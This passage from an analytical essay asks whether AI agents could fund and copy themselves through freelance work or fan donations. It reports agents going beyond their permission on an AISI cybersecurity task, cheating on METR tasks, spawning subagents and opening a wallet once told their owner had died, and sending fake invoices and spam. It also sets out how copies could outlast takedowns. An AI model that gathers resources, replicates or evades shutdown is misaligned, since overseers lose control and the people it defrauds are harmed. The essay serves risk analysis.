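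The fundraiser raised roughly $8 per agent-hour, with four agents working for 60 hours each (about 240 agent-hours). The merchandise contest made a total profit of $255, or a little over $2 per agent-hour if the agents kept to two hours each weekday (about 112 agent-hours). At MiniMax's rates, the busy agent in the earlier estimate would cost $3 an hour. By that rough standard, the donations would have covered the agents' computing, but the merchandise profit would not. However, the donations went to the charities, so the agents had no income from them.

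This is weaker evidence for the attention route than it looks, because attention helped to sell the merchandise too. Opus's first reported sale was of AI Village stickers. According to AI Digest's summary of the days after the contest, one viewer had bought a T-shirt in extra-small, the only size on offer, though they could not wear it. That viewer was probably paying for something other than the shirt itself. A better comparison would have the agents sell an ordinary service to customers who had never heard of them.

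Viewers also did unpaid work for the agents. They solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and explained Printful's controls to agents that blamed every obstacle on a bug. When Gemini got stuck on one page, a viewer worked out that the website was stopping it from selling shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. Other viewers falsely claimed that squirrel merchandise was booming, and agents began designing squirrel shirts.

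A year after the first fundraiser, AI Digest ran another with more capable models. It raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most donations in 2025 had come from people following the agents' progress, and that fewer people were interested the second time. AI Digest had also closed the chat to humans, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

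The newer agents were much better at producing things, and made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But they did most of their promotion on sites for other AIs, which had little reason to donate. On one small blogging site, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. At one point in the campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the agents had raised $115 from three supporters. The two fundraisers differed in too many ways to isolate one cause, but greater ability did not make up for a smaller audience.

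### From finished work to a living

An agent that does good work still has to find clients, and the jobs it completes have to pay for the ones it fails. Suppose a client pays only for acceptable work. An agent that applies for jobs on a freelance platform breaks even if:

w × [s × v × (1 − f) − c] ≥ b

The terms are:

- w is the share of applications that win a job.
- s is the share of those jobs for which the client accepts the work.
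- v is the price of a job.
- f is the platform's fee, as a share of the price.
- c is the cost of attempting a job, whether or not the client accepts the result.
- b is the cost of making an application.

If an agent spent the Center for AI Safety's standard limit of $50 on each attempt, and each accepted job paid the Remote Labor Index's median price of $200 minus an assumed 10 percent fee, it would lose money at Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent. It would receive an average of about $28 per job and lose $22, so finding more clients would increase its losses. Clients would have to accept about 28 percent of its work for it to break even on the jobs themselves. If they accepted half, it would make an average of $40 per job. If only one application in 20 won a job, that would leave $2 to cover each application. Writing an application with a language model costs less than a cent, so this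 might be enough, unless the platform charges applicants.

The terms also affect one another. A new account has no reviews, so w starts low, and each rejected piece of work can bring a bad review that lowers w further. An agent could lower its prices to attract its first clients, but a lower v requires a higher success rate.

Real clients also change their minds, give unclear instructions and ask for revisions. Each exchange adds to the history that the model must reread, which raises c. A dispute can cost the agent its whole fee, and the generous refunds in Project Vend suggest that some agents would concede too easily.

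People can help with much of this, but an agent that hires them must add their pay to its costs. VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners* describes Upwork's own tests of three AI systems on more than 300 jobs from its marketplace. Upwork's chief technology officer said the agents were not very good alone but completed far more projects when they worked with human experts. This finding suits Upwork, which makes its money by connecting clients with such experts, but the agents' weak results alone agree with the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

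In the future, agents may also earn less than the prices in these tests. Those are what human freelancers charged, and a client who knows that an AI can do the job may use one directly. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that Upwork's management acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less. The data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that new projects fell by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market.

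An agent with no reputation would most naturally start with those small, simple jobs. The pattern fits Huxiu's explanation that clients now do such work themselves with a chatbot, though the decline could have other causes.

Demand for AI-related work is growing, but that market is competitive too. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both findings can be true, since AI contracts could be larger than other contracts even while their average value falls. Larger projects are little help to a beginner, and clients sought expert experience for nearly half of the AI-related IT projects in Huxiu's figures.

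Finally, someone must be able to receive the money. In *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, EmaadS, writing as a Claude-based coding agent, concludes that trust was a greater obstacle than the work. Almost every source of cash required an identity check, a login tied to a real person, a payout account or an existing audience. Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that AI Village got around this in its merchandise contest by lending the agents an organizer's details for verification.

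An operator can do the same for an agent on an ordinary freelance platform, if the platform's rules allow it. The platform then pays the operator, as Twitch pays Vedal. An agent can join NEAR's market with only a cryptocurrency wallet and keep what it earns, but the work there pays very little.

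## What must happen before income makes an agent independent?

An agent with an income becomes independent only if it also controls the money, can buy computing power with it, keeps running when somebody closes one of its accounts or shuts down one of its servers, and finds new income when an old source ends. People can still intervene at each of these steps. In tests up to 2025, AI models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at keeping the computing power.

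### Controlling the money

An agent controls its money only if nobody else, including whoever set up the wallet, has a copy of the key. Qu and colleagues point out that the cryptocurrency network cannot disable the wallet.

Outsiders can still make the money hard to use. Blockchain records are public, and a commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, argued that an agent would struggle greatly to hide where its money came from. The essay suggests that financial companies should decide in advance when to require a stricter identity check from a suspected agent.

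An agent can receive money more easily from attention than from paid work. Strangers could send tokens to Truth Terminal as soon as it had a public wallet address, whereas ordinary freelance platforms pay people who have proved their identity. Attention loses this advantage if fans pay through a site such as Twitch, which sends the money to the account holder.

### Buying computing

An agent has to pay for a server to run its program and for access to a language model. Qu and colleagues name two companies that sell language model access for cryptocurrency and report that some new cloud services also accept it, so an agent does not strictly need a bank account. The cloud service or the model supplier can still close the agent's account. The model supplier is especially well placed to notice a problem, because every request the agent makes to the model passes through its systems.

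Service income suits this step better when customers pay in a currency that the sellers accept. An agent that holds memecoins must first find someone to buy them, but a popular persona may have admirers who will open accounts for it. An agent with money can also hire people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a test of such abilities, in April 2025. It has 20 evaluations of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models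 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

The five strongest models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing. They had more trouble installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that in a real attempt a model would have to complete several in sequence undetected. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. AISI judged the models it tested unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

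Models have improved since then, but AISI's blog had announced no newer RepliBench scores by late October 2026. More recently, the *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, but were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. An agent needs these last three skills when somebody is trying to shut it down.

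### What an agent has to copy

To survive the closure of its server, an agent needs a copy elsewhere or some way of starting one.

Much of the concern about self-copying AI involves a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that a model with 500 billion weights would fill about a terabyte. Uploading that much over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits per second, would take more than nine days. Some developers have also added safeguards against such transfers.

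Copying an agent requires much less. The essay's main example is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools and memory. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the software. Even an agent with a megabyte of notes could upload them in about a second. The copy can use the same commercial model as the original.

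| What the new copy runs on | What the agent has to transfer | Who can still cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model, used over the internet | Its own text files | The model supplier, the host and payment companies |
| An openly available model | Its own text files; it can download the model | The owner of the chips, the host and payment companies |
| A stolen copy of a commercial model | Its text files and the model's weights | The owner of the chips, the host and payment companies |

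The "spores" that preserve Spiral Personas are also small text files, but a person has to paste them into a new chat. An OpenClaw agent with the right passwords could do the copying itself. Either way, the copy cannot generate any text if the model supplier refuses its requests.

An agent can respond by switching to another supplier or to an openly available model. The essay's author, replying to a comment, expected early self-copying agents to need one of the few leading commercial models, because the open ones were still poor at long tasks. Those few companies could therefore stop most of these agents. But AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the leaders. If the gap stays that small, abilities that first appear in commercial models will soon be available in open models, which no supplier can withdraw.

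### How fast copies must multiply

Qu and colleagues express the condition for a group of copies to persist as a race between two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start, and λ_takedown is the takedown rate, at which people find copies and shut them down. Copies can also run out of money, lose a password or damage their own software. The condition is too lenient unless these losses count on the right-hand side as well.

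Qu and colleagues don't connect this race to income in a formula, but one can do so with a simple model. Suppose each copy has a surplus of p dollars a week after paying its own costs, and each new copy needs K dollars to get started. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new ones, and a share d of them is lost each week, their number will grow if:

p / K > d

The blogging agent described earlier would have a surplus of about $32 a week if its claimed revenue was real and it cost a dollar an hour to run. If each new copy started with $168, enough to run for its first week, a copy could pay for 0.19 new ones a week. The group would grow only if it lost fewer than 19 percent of its copies each week, so an average copy would have to last more than about five weeks. An agent that only breaks even could not pay to replace any copies it lost.

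Even a group that grows on average can die out early by bad luck. If copies start at random at twice the rate they disappear, a group that begins with one copy has a one-in-two chance of eventually dying out, while a group that begins with ten has about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Another commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected agents to make many poorly funded copies of themselves, because today's agents are bad at protecting their money. If a thief tricks one copy out of its share, the others still have theirs. In the commenter's example, a parent agent with enough cryptocurrency for 500 million tokens of model use splits it among 100 copies, so each can buy 5 million. By MiniMax's figures, that would cover fewer than two software repairs, so each copy would need a paying customer almost immediately.

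These calculations assume that copies fail independently, but copies that share a model supplier, a wallet or a platform can all stop on the same day. Ten copies that rely on three different suppliers may therefore be harder to stop than a thousand that rely on one.

Service agents can multiply by finding different clients until they begin to compete for the same jobs. A second Truth Terminal would share the first one's audience from the start, and its jokes would no longer be unique. Private companions are an exception, because each user who is attached to one can support a separate copy and keep the files needed to restore it.

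### Replacing a lost source of income

An agent can lose its income if a platform changes the rules or customers lose interest. At the highest of Qu and colleagues' four levels, an agent would respond by revising its methods and undoing any change that made its results worse. They concede that this is still unreliable, because agents that revise their own instructions often break something that used to work. Early mistakes also accumulate when an agent bases later decisions on its own output.

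Selling services probably makes it easier for an agent to change what it sells, because a buyer who wants working code does not care what the agent sold last month. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes an imagined family of freelance agents, one of which stops bidding for jobs on a crowded platform and sells its own software instead. The new business takes a long time to succeed, so even in the story the agent needs savings.

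A persona can sell new things to the same fans, such as shirts or subscriptions. But it may lose those fans if its character changes. Many GPT-4o users objected to such a change when OpenAI replaced that model. According to Qu and colleagues, most agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically memecoins, so one change in a platform's policy could ruin them.

### Where would the motive come from?

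An agent could have all these abilities and never use them. The simplest reason for it to gather resources is that an operator told it to earn money or, as with Automaton, to survive. It may keep following that instruction after the operator loses interest.

Selection among copies could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If agents behave differently and pass those differences on, the versions that gather more money and make more copies will become more common. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes a descendant that discovers some clients will pay 20 percent in advance. It takes the deposits, does no work and makes dozens of copies of itself before the platforms notice.

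The essay presents its story as an illustration, not a prediction, and the figures are optimistic. The first agent starts with $50 and makes a $10 profit on its first job after spending $30 on computing. At that rate it would need 15 jobs to reach the $200 that the story gives it after two days and "a few jobs". The agent first copied itself because its creator had told it to do so whenever its balance exceeded $150, not because of selection. In the real Spore.fun experiment, all thirteen descendants were gone within five months, which left little time for useful differences to accumulate.

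Efforts to shut agents down could also act as selection. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compared a partial shutdown to an unfinished course of antibiotics, because the copies that are hardest to remove survive and then have less competition.

An agent might also decide on its own to gather resources. More money and computing power help with almost any task, so an agent could seek them even if survival weren't one of its goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training encourages this, because developers reward models for aggressively pursuing the problems they are given, or for convincing people that they have solved them. It quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks.

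The evidence for unauthorized behavior has grown stronger. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. In July 2026, AISI found that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet, across 10 of 122 runs.

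Those agents had a security problem to solve, and AISI does not describe them as trying to earn money or set up lasting copies. The incident shows that agents can go well beyond their permission while pursuing an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would build up an independent income over months. One OpenClaw user who commented on *Personality Self-Replicators* said their agent instead kept stopping to ask for permission.

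### An experiment with scarce resources

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested how agents treat resources they need to keep running. The study used 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on a GPT or DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it used the model. An agent stopped permanently when its energy reached zero. Each world lasted up to 25 days and offered three cybersecurity tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whichever agent solved them.

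Agents could send messages, give each other energy and hold elections. In some worlds the election winner decided who got the tasks, and in others the software assigned them at random. Zhang and Shang then made three variants of the worlds where the winner assigned tasks. One removed the instruction to survive, one replaced the political terms with neutral symbols, and one let agents continue with no energy.

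| Version | Worlds | Gifts and loans of energy | Transfers that kept the recipient running | Promises of access to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns tasks | 6 | 52 | 16 | 10 |
| Winner has no power | 6 | 34 | 13 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 14 | 6 |
| Neutral symbols | 4 | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| Energy not needed to continue | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 |

Removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents rescued one another. Removing the need for energy almost ended energy transfers between agents, but they still competed for tasks and held 89 contested elections. Zhang and Shang conclude that what a resource allows agents to do matters more than how the instructions describe it. If so, deleting a line about survival from an agent's instructions may not stop the agent from gathering resources.

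The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each of the three variations had only two worlds per model family, and the families behaved differently. Nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and all of the rise in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. The experiment also can't show whether the agents were planning for future needs, inferring from the rules that they were supposed to stay alive, or imitating the many human stories about elections and shortages in their training data.

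The agents also earned too little to support themselves. In the 12 worlds that compared powerful and powerless winners, they earned 944 units of energy in total, about a quarter of what they were charged for upkeep and model use. They lasted about 11 days on average, while an agent that never used its model could have lasted 12. Because solving a task created energy automatically, no agent had to find a customer or attract an audience.

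### Would a willing sponsor be enough?

An agent may not need an income if somebody is willing to pay its bills. At a dollar an hour, running one continuously would cost about $8,800 a year, which many hobbyists could afford. A text companion might cost only $11 a month. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people may help an agent because it persuades or pays them, or because they believe in the project. A sponsor can also supply the identity documents that an agent cannot buy honestly.

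The usual reply is that a sponsor can withdraw. Having several sponsors helps less than expected. If each sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of quitting in any month, a single sponsor lasts ten months on average, and the last of ten independent sponsors quits after an average of about 28 months. To continue for longer, the agent must keep attracting new sponsors, so it depends on attention even if it never holds any money.

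Unlike continuing support, one person's large gift can make an agent independent for a while, even if the agent never earns a steady income. If Andreessen had sent his $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet that only Truth Terminal controlled, he could not have taken it back, and the bot could have paid for nearly two years of computing at the earlier estimate.

It is less clear why a developer would give up control of an agent that makes money. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent spread across many platforms is harder for any one company to suspend, so it should earn more over time. But a developer can get most of that benefit while keeping a key to the wallet, and giving up the key would mean losing the profits. Qu and colleagues also describe developers who release an agent as an open-ended experiment and don't expect to be paid, and full independence makes more sense for them.

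## Which route is likelier to produce independent, resource-acquiring agents?

Attention is more likely than paid work to produce the first independent agent, because one large gift could pay for years of computing. Paid work is more likely to produce large numbers of independent agents, but only if they learn to consistently earn more than they spend. The richest agent today would be one with a famous persona, though that could change as agents get better at running businesses. Much of this comparison is inferred from separate cases, because few published works compare the two routes.

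### The case for attention

The argument for attention has four premises:

- An entertainer needs less competence than a worker.
- One gift can pay for years of computing.
- Gifts carry few duties.
- Supporters may defend a persona when somebody tries to shut it down.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, gives some support to the first premise. It argues that agents seeking the highest return currently speculate in tokens instead of providing useful services. It relies on a study by Mafrur, who concluded that most AI tokens are used mainly for speculation. This finding shows where the people behind AI token projects have found money, but it is only weak evidence of what an agent would choose for itself.

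Hu and Rong reach a similar conclusion about Spore.fun, where hype affected the agents' survival more than any trait in their original design. The tokens of such blockchain-based agents can be worth a lot on paper. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, an essay about self-replicating agents, cites a total market value of $10 billion for them in December 2024.

Truth Terminal also became famous without being very capable. But Ayrey chose which of its posts to publish, so some of the competence was his. Most people who seek attention earn little from it, even when they find an audience. The Honest Broker's *Are We Now Living in a Parasite Culture?* describes a woman with 713,000 TikTok followers whose videos had 11 million views and earned her $1.85 in five months. At a dollar an hour, that would run an agent for less than two hours. The article adds that even well-paid influencers usually make their money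 from other sources, such as merchandise or brand deals, which takes some business skill.

So a persona may need little competence to become famous, but it needs a great deal of luck. For the first independent agent, long odds matter less than they would for a business, because many people can try and only one has to succeed. Suppose each new persona has one chance in 1,000 of receiving a gift large enough to live on. If 1,000 people launch one each, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

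1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

No sensible investor would fund all 1,000, but hobbyists who each pay for one don't need the group to make a profit.

### How long would a gift last?

At $1 an hour, Andreessen's $50,000 would pay for 50,000 hours of computing, or about 5.7 years of continuous operation, compared with the nearly two years estimated earlier at $3 an hour. Both estimates hold only if the money keeps its value. Andreessen paid in bitcoin, and if bitcoin's price had halved before the agent spent any, the gift would have lasted half as long.

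Falling costs could make a gift last much longer. If the price of running the same agent halved at the end of every year, the agent would pay about $8,800 in the first year, $4,400 in the second and $2,200 in the third. The total would never reach $18,000, so a $50,000 gift would last indefinitely.

A persona could benefit more easily than a worker from the falling price of older models. Its fans may want it to stay the same, as many GPT-4o users did, so it can keep using an old and increasingly cheap model until suppliers withdraw it. A freelance programmer on a five-year-old model would lose jobs to rivals on newer ones, so it would have to spend much of the saving on upgrades.

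The third premise, that gifts carry few duties, holds best for one-off gifts. The donor hasn't ordered anything, so the agent owes no revisions or refunds. It also doesn't need a contract, which matters because, as Xu points out, agents cannot enter into contracts. Other attention income comes with more expectations. Subscribers to a live stream want the show to continue, and many of the traders who sent Truth Terminal their coins wanted publicity.

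The evidence that supporters will defend a persona is mixed. Complaints from GPT-4o's users helped win that model six more months in ChatGPT, but those users were complaining to a company that wanted their subscriptions. Supporters of an independent agent would have to help in other ways, such as lending it accounts or hosting a copy. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario about AI systems that escape and copy themselves, suggests that some of these systems might focus on building a base of human supporters, and compares this to the AI rights movement. No known group of supporters has yet kept an agent running against a determined effort to remove it.

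### The case for paid work

Paid work may have some advantages over attention. The income can recur and can grow as the agent becomes more capable, and the work may develop skills that also help the agent manage its resources.

Much of the published case for paid work comes from two essays. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will compete well at any task they can do, because they can afford to work for much less than a person. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes a scenario in which a single AI agent working as a freelance programmer has thousands of descendants six months later. Qu and colleagues add that an agent needs only one profitable specialty.

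Recurring income is still mostly a hope. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of the agents running its real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. However, the San Francisco shop was still losing Andon Labs' money after four months.

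Sales to other programs are not necessarily steady either. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracks services that agents can call automatically, such as a data lookup that costs a few cents. It recorded 34 percent fewer payments in the last week of November 2026 than in the week before. One service, X Pay, accounted for more than two-thirds of the payments, so a change at a single company could explain much of the fall.

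There is better evidence that performance improves with capability for paid work than for attention. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent in about eight months. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the later figure as 16.1 percent. There is no comparable trend for attention. AI Village's second charity fundraiser used more capable agents than the first but raised about a quarter as much money.

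The Remote Labor Index, however, measures only whether the work is good enough. An agent's rivals and clients can buy the same improved models, and if everyone's agent doubles its output, buyers may pay half as much for each job.

As for the third advantage, *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* gives an example of a useful skill. One agent keeps getting stuck in the same errors, so it tells its first copy to log every attempted fix. The copy then solves a bug with half as much computing. If this habit halved the $30 cost of the story's first job, the profit would rise from $10 to $25, and the agent could save for its next copy two and a half times as fast.

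But paid work is not the only way to acquire such skills. A language model does not automatically learn from the jobs it does, so someone or something has to save each lesson and supply it next time. Most of a model's ability to keep accounts or compare prices comes from its developer's training, and an entertainer that rents the same model gets that ability too. Zhang and Shang found that agents in their simulation produced, traded and negotiated over resources without explicit economic instructions or lessons from customers, though they were not good at it.

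The two routes may still favor different habits. An agent that loses money on a job gets a clear signal to change something, while a persona that receives $50,000 for a joke learns little about budgeting and can go on wasting money for years.

### A growth example

An agent that earns more than it spends can pay for copies of itself. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes this as part of the Automaton's design, in which a profitable agent puts money into a new copy's wallet.

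Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has $5 a day left after expenses and that starting a new copy costs $100. Twenty copies can then fund one new copy a day, so their number grows by 5 percent a day and doubles in about 14 days. If people shut down 5 percent of the copies each day, the growth stops. If they shut down 4 percent, the number still doubles, but in about 70 days.

This growth rate is close to the one in *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*. To go from one agent to 2,000 in six months, the family must grow by about 4.3 percent a day. At $100 per copy, each agent would need a surplus of about $4.30 a day, assuming no losses.

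The surplus is fragile because it is the difference between two larger numbers. At $1 an hour, a copy that runs continuously costs $24 a day, so it must bring in $29 to have $5 left. The table shows how the surplus changes if competition lowers the copy's income while its costs stay the same.

| Daily income per copy | Daily surplus | Time to double with no takedowns | Daily takedown rate that stops growth |
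|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | $5 | 14 days | 5% |
| $27 | $3 | 23 days | 3% |
| $25 | $1 | 70 days | 1% |
| $24 | $0 | Never | Any |

A 17 percent fall in income is enough to end the growth. Competition can therefore help a shutdown campaign by lowering the agents' income, since agents with a small surplus can't replace even a few lost copies.

### Competition and limited demand

Successful agents create their own competition when they copy themselves. In *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, one descendant wins more jobs by bidding below the usual price, and its copies inherit the tactic. After six months there are too many agents for the available jobs, and some families die out. Qu and colleagues also expect self-funding agents to push down pay for standardized online work, because they can work all day and copy themselves cheaply. They discuss this mainly as a threat to human freelancers,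 but lower pay would reduce the agents' own income just as directly.

An agreement to keep prices up would be much harder to enforce among thousands of anonymous freelance agents than among a few simulated vending machines, where the price-fixing that Vending Times describes broke down.

An independent agent has one advantage over an owned agent, because it doesn't have to earn a profit for an owner. If an owner insists on making $5 a day, an independent agent with the same costs could charge $5 a day less and still break even. But it would then have no money left to make copies of itself. It would also face costs that its rival avoids, such as fees for exchanging cryptocurrency and spare servers in case one is shut down, so the advantage is probably small.

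Even without price cuts, customers have limited budgets. Suppose they spend $29,000 a day on a kind of work that agents can do, and each copy can handle at most $29 worth a day. A family that starts with one copy and grows 5 percent a day would reach 1,000 copies after about 142 days, enough to do all the work. Any more copies would have to share the same income, and at about 1,208 copies none would have a surplus. A takedown rate of 2 percent a day would lower that limit only to about 1,115, so once the family was established, demand would limit its size much more than takedowns would.

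The market for automated services looks very small. In the 30 days to December 2, 2026, AgentMarketIndex measured use of 96,056 services. Calls to them were worth $74,931 at list prices, or about 78 cents per service, though according to the site this is not money received. Even if customers had paid in full, the total would have covered only about 104 agents running continuously at a dollar an hour. Many of the listed services are simple programs that cost far less to run, and agents can also sell to people, so 104 is not a limit on the number of working agents. But the small total suggests that agents selling to one another can't yet support a large population.

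An audience limits the number of entertainers even more strictly. Suppose a persona's fans give it $100 a day and each copy costs $24 a day to run. One copy has a daily surplus of $76. If four copies entertain the same fans for the same total, the surplus falls to $4, and a fifth copy would create a loss. A spare copy may be useful for safety, but copying doesn't increase the persona's income unless the copies find new fans.

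Companions avoid this problem because each can have its own user, but the number of willing users is also limited. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that once enough people have one of these personas, the personas will start competing for the same users, and that this will favor more harmful ones. It also points out that personas must survive losing their models every few months, which would repeatedly reduce their numbers.

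At present, the available computing power could support far more agents than the available customers could. The discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* includes an estimate that escaped AI systems of roughly human ability at many tasks would number a few million at most, because each would need so much hardware.

### Would an operator let go?

On both routes, the operator usually keeps the income. More income can therefore make an agent less likely to become independent, because the operator has more to lose if it does.

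But independence may be worth more to an agent that entertains than to one that does paid work. GOAT's price fell sharply when traders suspected that a person was writing Truth Terminal's posts, so a persona's operator has a commercial reason to give up control of it. A client who hires a programmer usually wants a person or company to hold responsible, which makes the services of a freelance agent that nobody controls harder to sell.

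The operator of a persona could pretend to have given up control of it, which costs less than actually doing so and lets the operator keep the money. Pretending becomes harder if buyers demand proof. Secure hardware can provide some proof, if the operator keeps no switch like the one Spore.fun's developers had. No published study appears to have tested how much more people will pay for a persona that has proved its independence.

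An operator could also die or lose interest. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a November 2026 experiment in which a developer called Vechen told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, Gemini 4 Neon checked the bank balance and its subscription's expiry date, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 subordinate agents. In 30 hours, they won about $5 in online contests for AI systems.

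That is about 17 cents an hour, well below the dollar an hour that even one agent might cost. Vechen had also connected the model to his own software, which lets an agent schedule its work and change its own code. No one has independently confirmed the account. OhmyNews reports that the agent stopped working after he cut off its internet access, its cloud account and the site where it earned money. But the English sentence it quotes from him ends "none of it worked", which could instead mean that his attempts to stop the agent failed.

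### Fame, shutdowns and fraud

Fame helps an agent raise money but also makes it easier to stop. Hu and Rong note that X requires accounts using its developer tools to keep a verified phone number, which gives the platform another way to control a persona that depends on it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly criticized the Automaton before anyone had independently shown that a copy could earn enough to cover its own costs. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should allow an agent's funds to be frozen or seized, and a famous persona with a known wallet would be an obvious first target.

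Agents that do obscure paid work are less likely to be noticed. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent that does no visible harm would look like any other web program that uses a language model. This advantage matters more after the first agent appears, because later ones probably won't surprise the authorities as the first may.

Fraud may pay better than either honest route. On a $40 job, the dishonest agents in *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* would collect an $8 deposit by sending a few messages, while an honest one would have to finish the work to make its $10 profit. A dishonest agent could collect many deposits in the time it takes to finish one job.

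Bottleneck Labs' experiment shows how an agent can move from ordinary selling to fraud. After email providers blocked messages from the agent running on Qwen 3.8, it began sending fake invoices. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one person complained publicly. Neither tactic earned anything, but the researchers cancelled the invoices too soon to learn how many people would have paid.

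Raising money through attention can also lead to fraud. The same essay gives the hypothetical example of a lonely man who pays the bills of an online girlfriend he has never seen on video. A persona needs much the same skills to ask honestly for support as to invent an eviction notice.

Fraud increases both the surplus and the risk of a shutdown. In the growth example, doubling the surplus to $10 a day would let the number of copies grow by 10 percent a day, but the number would shrink if complaints raised the takedown rate to 12 percent. Fraudulent agents would therefore do best where platforms and police respond slowly. Qu and colleagues think training models to respect the law can reduce this danger but not remove it. A developer who wants a dishonest agent can also choose a model without such training.

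### Combining the routes

An agent can combine the two routes, which can solve some of the problems of each. A gift is most useful to a worker that nearly breaks even. An agent that costs $24 a day to run and earns $12 could run on a $50,000 gift for about 11 years, compared with 5.7 years if it earned nothing. An agent that already earns a surplus could spend the gift on copies. At $100 each, $50,000 would start 500 of them. Starting from one copy and growing at 5 percent a day, it would take about 127 days to reach that number. Losing a few copies would also matter much less with 500 running.

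A worker can also use its story to find customers. Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* describes iLands, a platform with about 80,000 active agents, each with its own personality and a limited computing budget. In September 2026, an agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind who studies AI ethics. Pip said it was looking for small paid jobs, not help, and had enough money to run for about two and a half months.

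Shevlin posted the email on X. According to iLands, a reader then offered Pip a $20 job, and a day later somebody paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. Newmoney attributes the $50 payment to another user, while SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* reports that Shevlin bought a two-page text about Pip's work and how it saw itself. In either case, the buyer wanted the text from Pip rather than from an anonymous program, so most of the $70 was attention income, even though it was paid for a job.

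Other iLands agents would struggle to repeat this. If all 80,000 earned $70 the same way, people would have to spend $5.6 million on emails and essays that became less surprising each time. Newmoney cites a report in *Nature* that researchers were already receiving large numbers of requests from agents for money or time. Pip also depends on its platform. SMARTmania explains that when an iLands agent runs out of credit, the platform pauses it but keeps its memory, so a sympathetic person can later revive it by adding credit, even if it has failed as a worker.

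Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an attempt to sell the story directly. An AI operator called Tally has $100 and 60 days to make $10,000, which would take 257 sales of its $39 guide to running an agent like itself. By the second evening it had attracted 24 visitors and sold no copies. It had also found a similar AI-run business that still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Two days is too short to judge Tally, but the older business suggests that being an AI is no longer enough to attract buyers.

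Combining paid work with flattery could be more durable. Freelancers spend much of their effort finding new clients, so an agent that makes an existing client feel clever might save money by getting repeat orders. The danger is that it would be too eager to please, which cost Claudius so much. Another Andon Labs agent offered credits on such generous terms that they amounted to a bad loan, and filled its messages with "trust" and "business" scores because a customer had asked it to. A flattering worker would need the same kind of fixed price limits as an AI shopkeeper.

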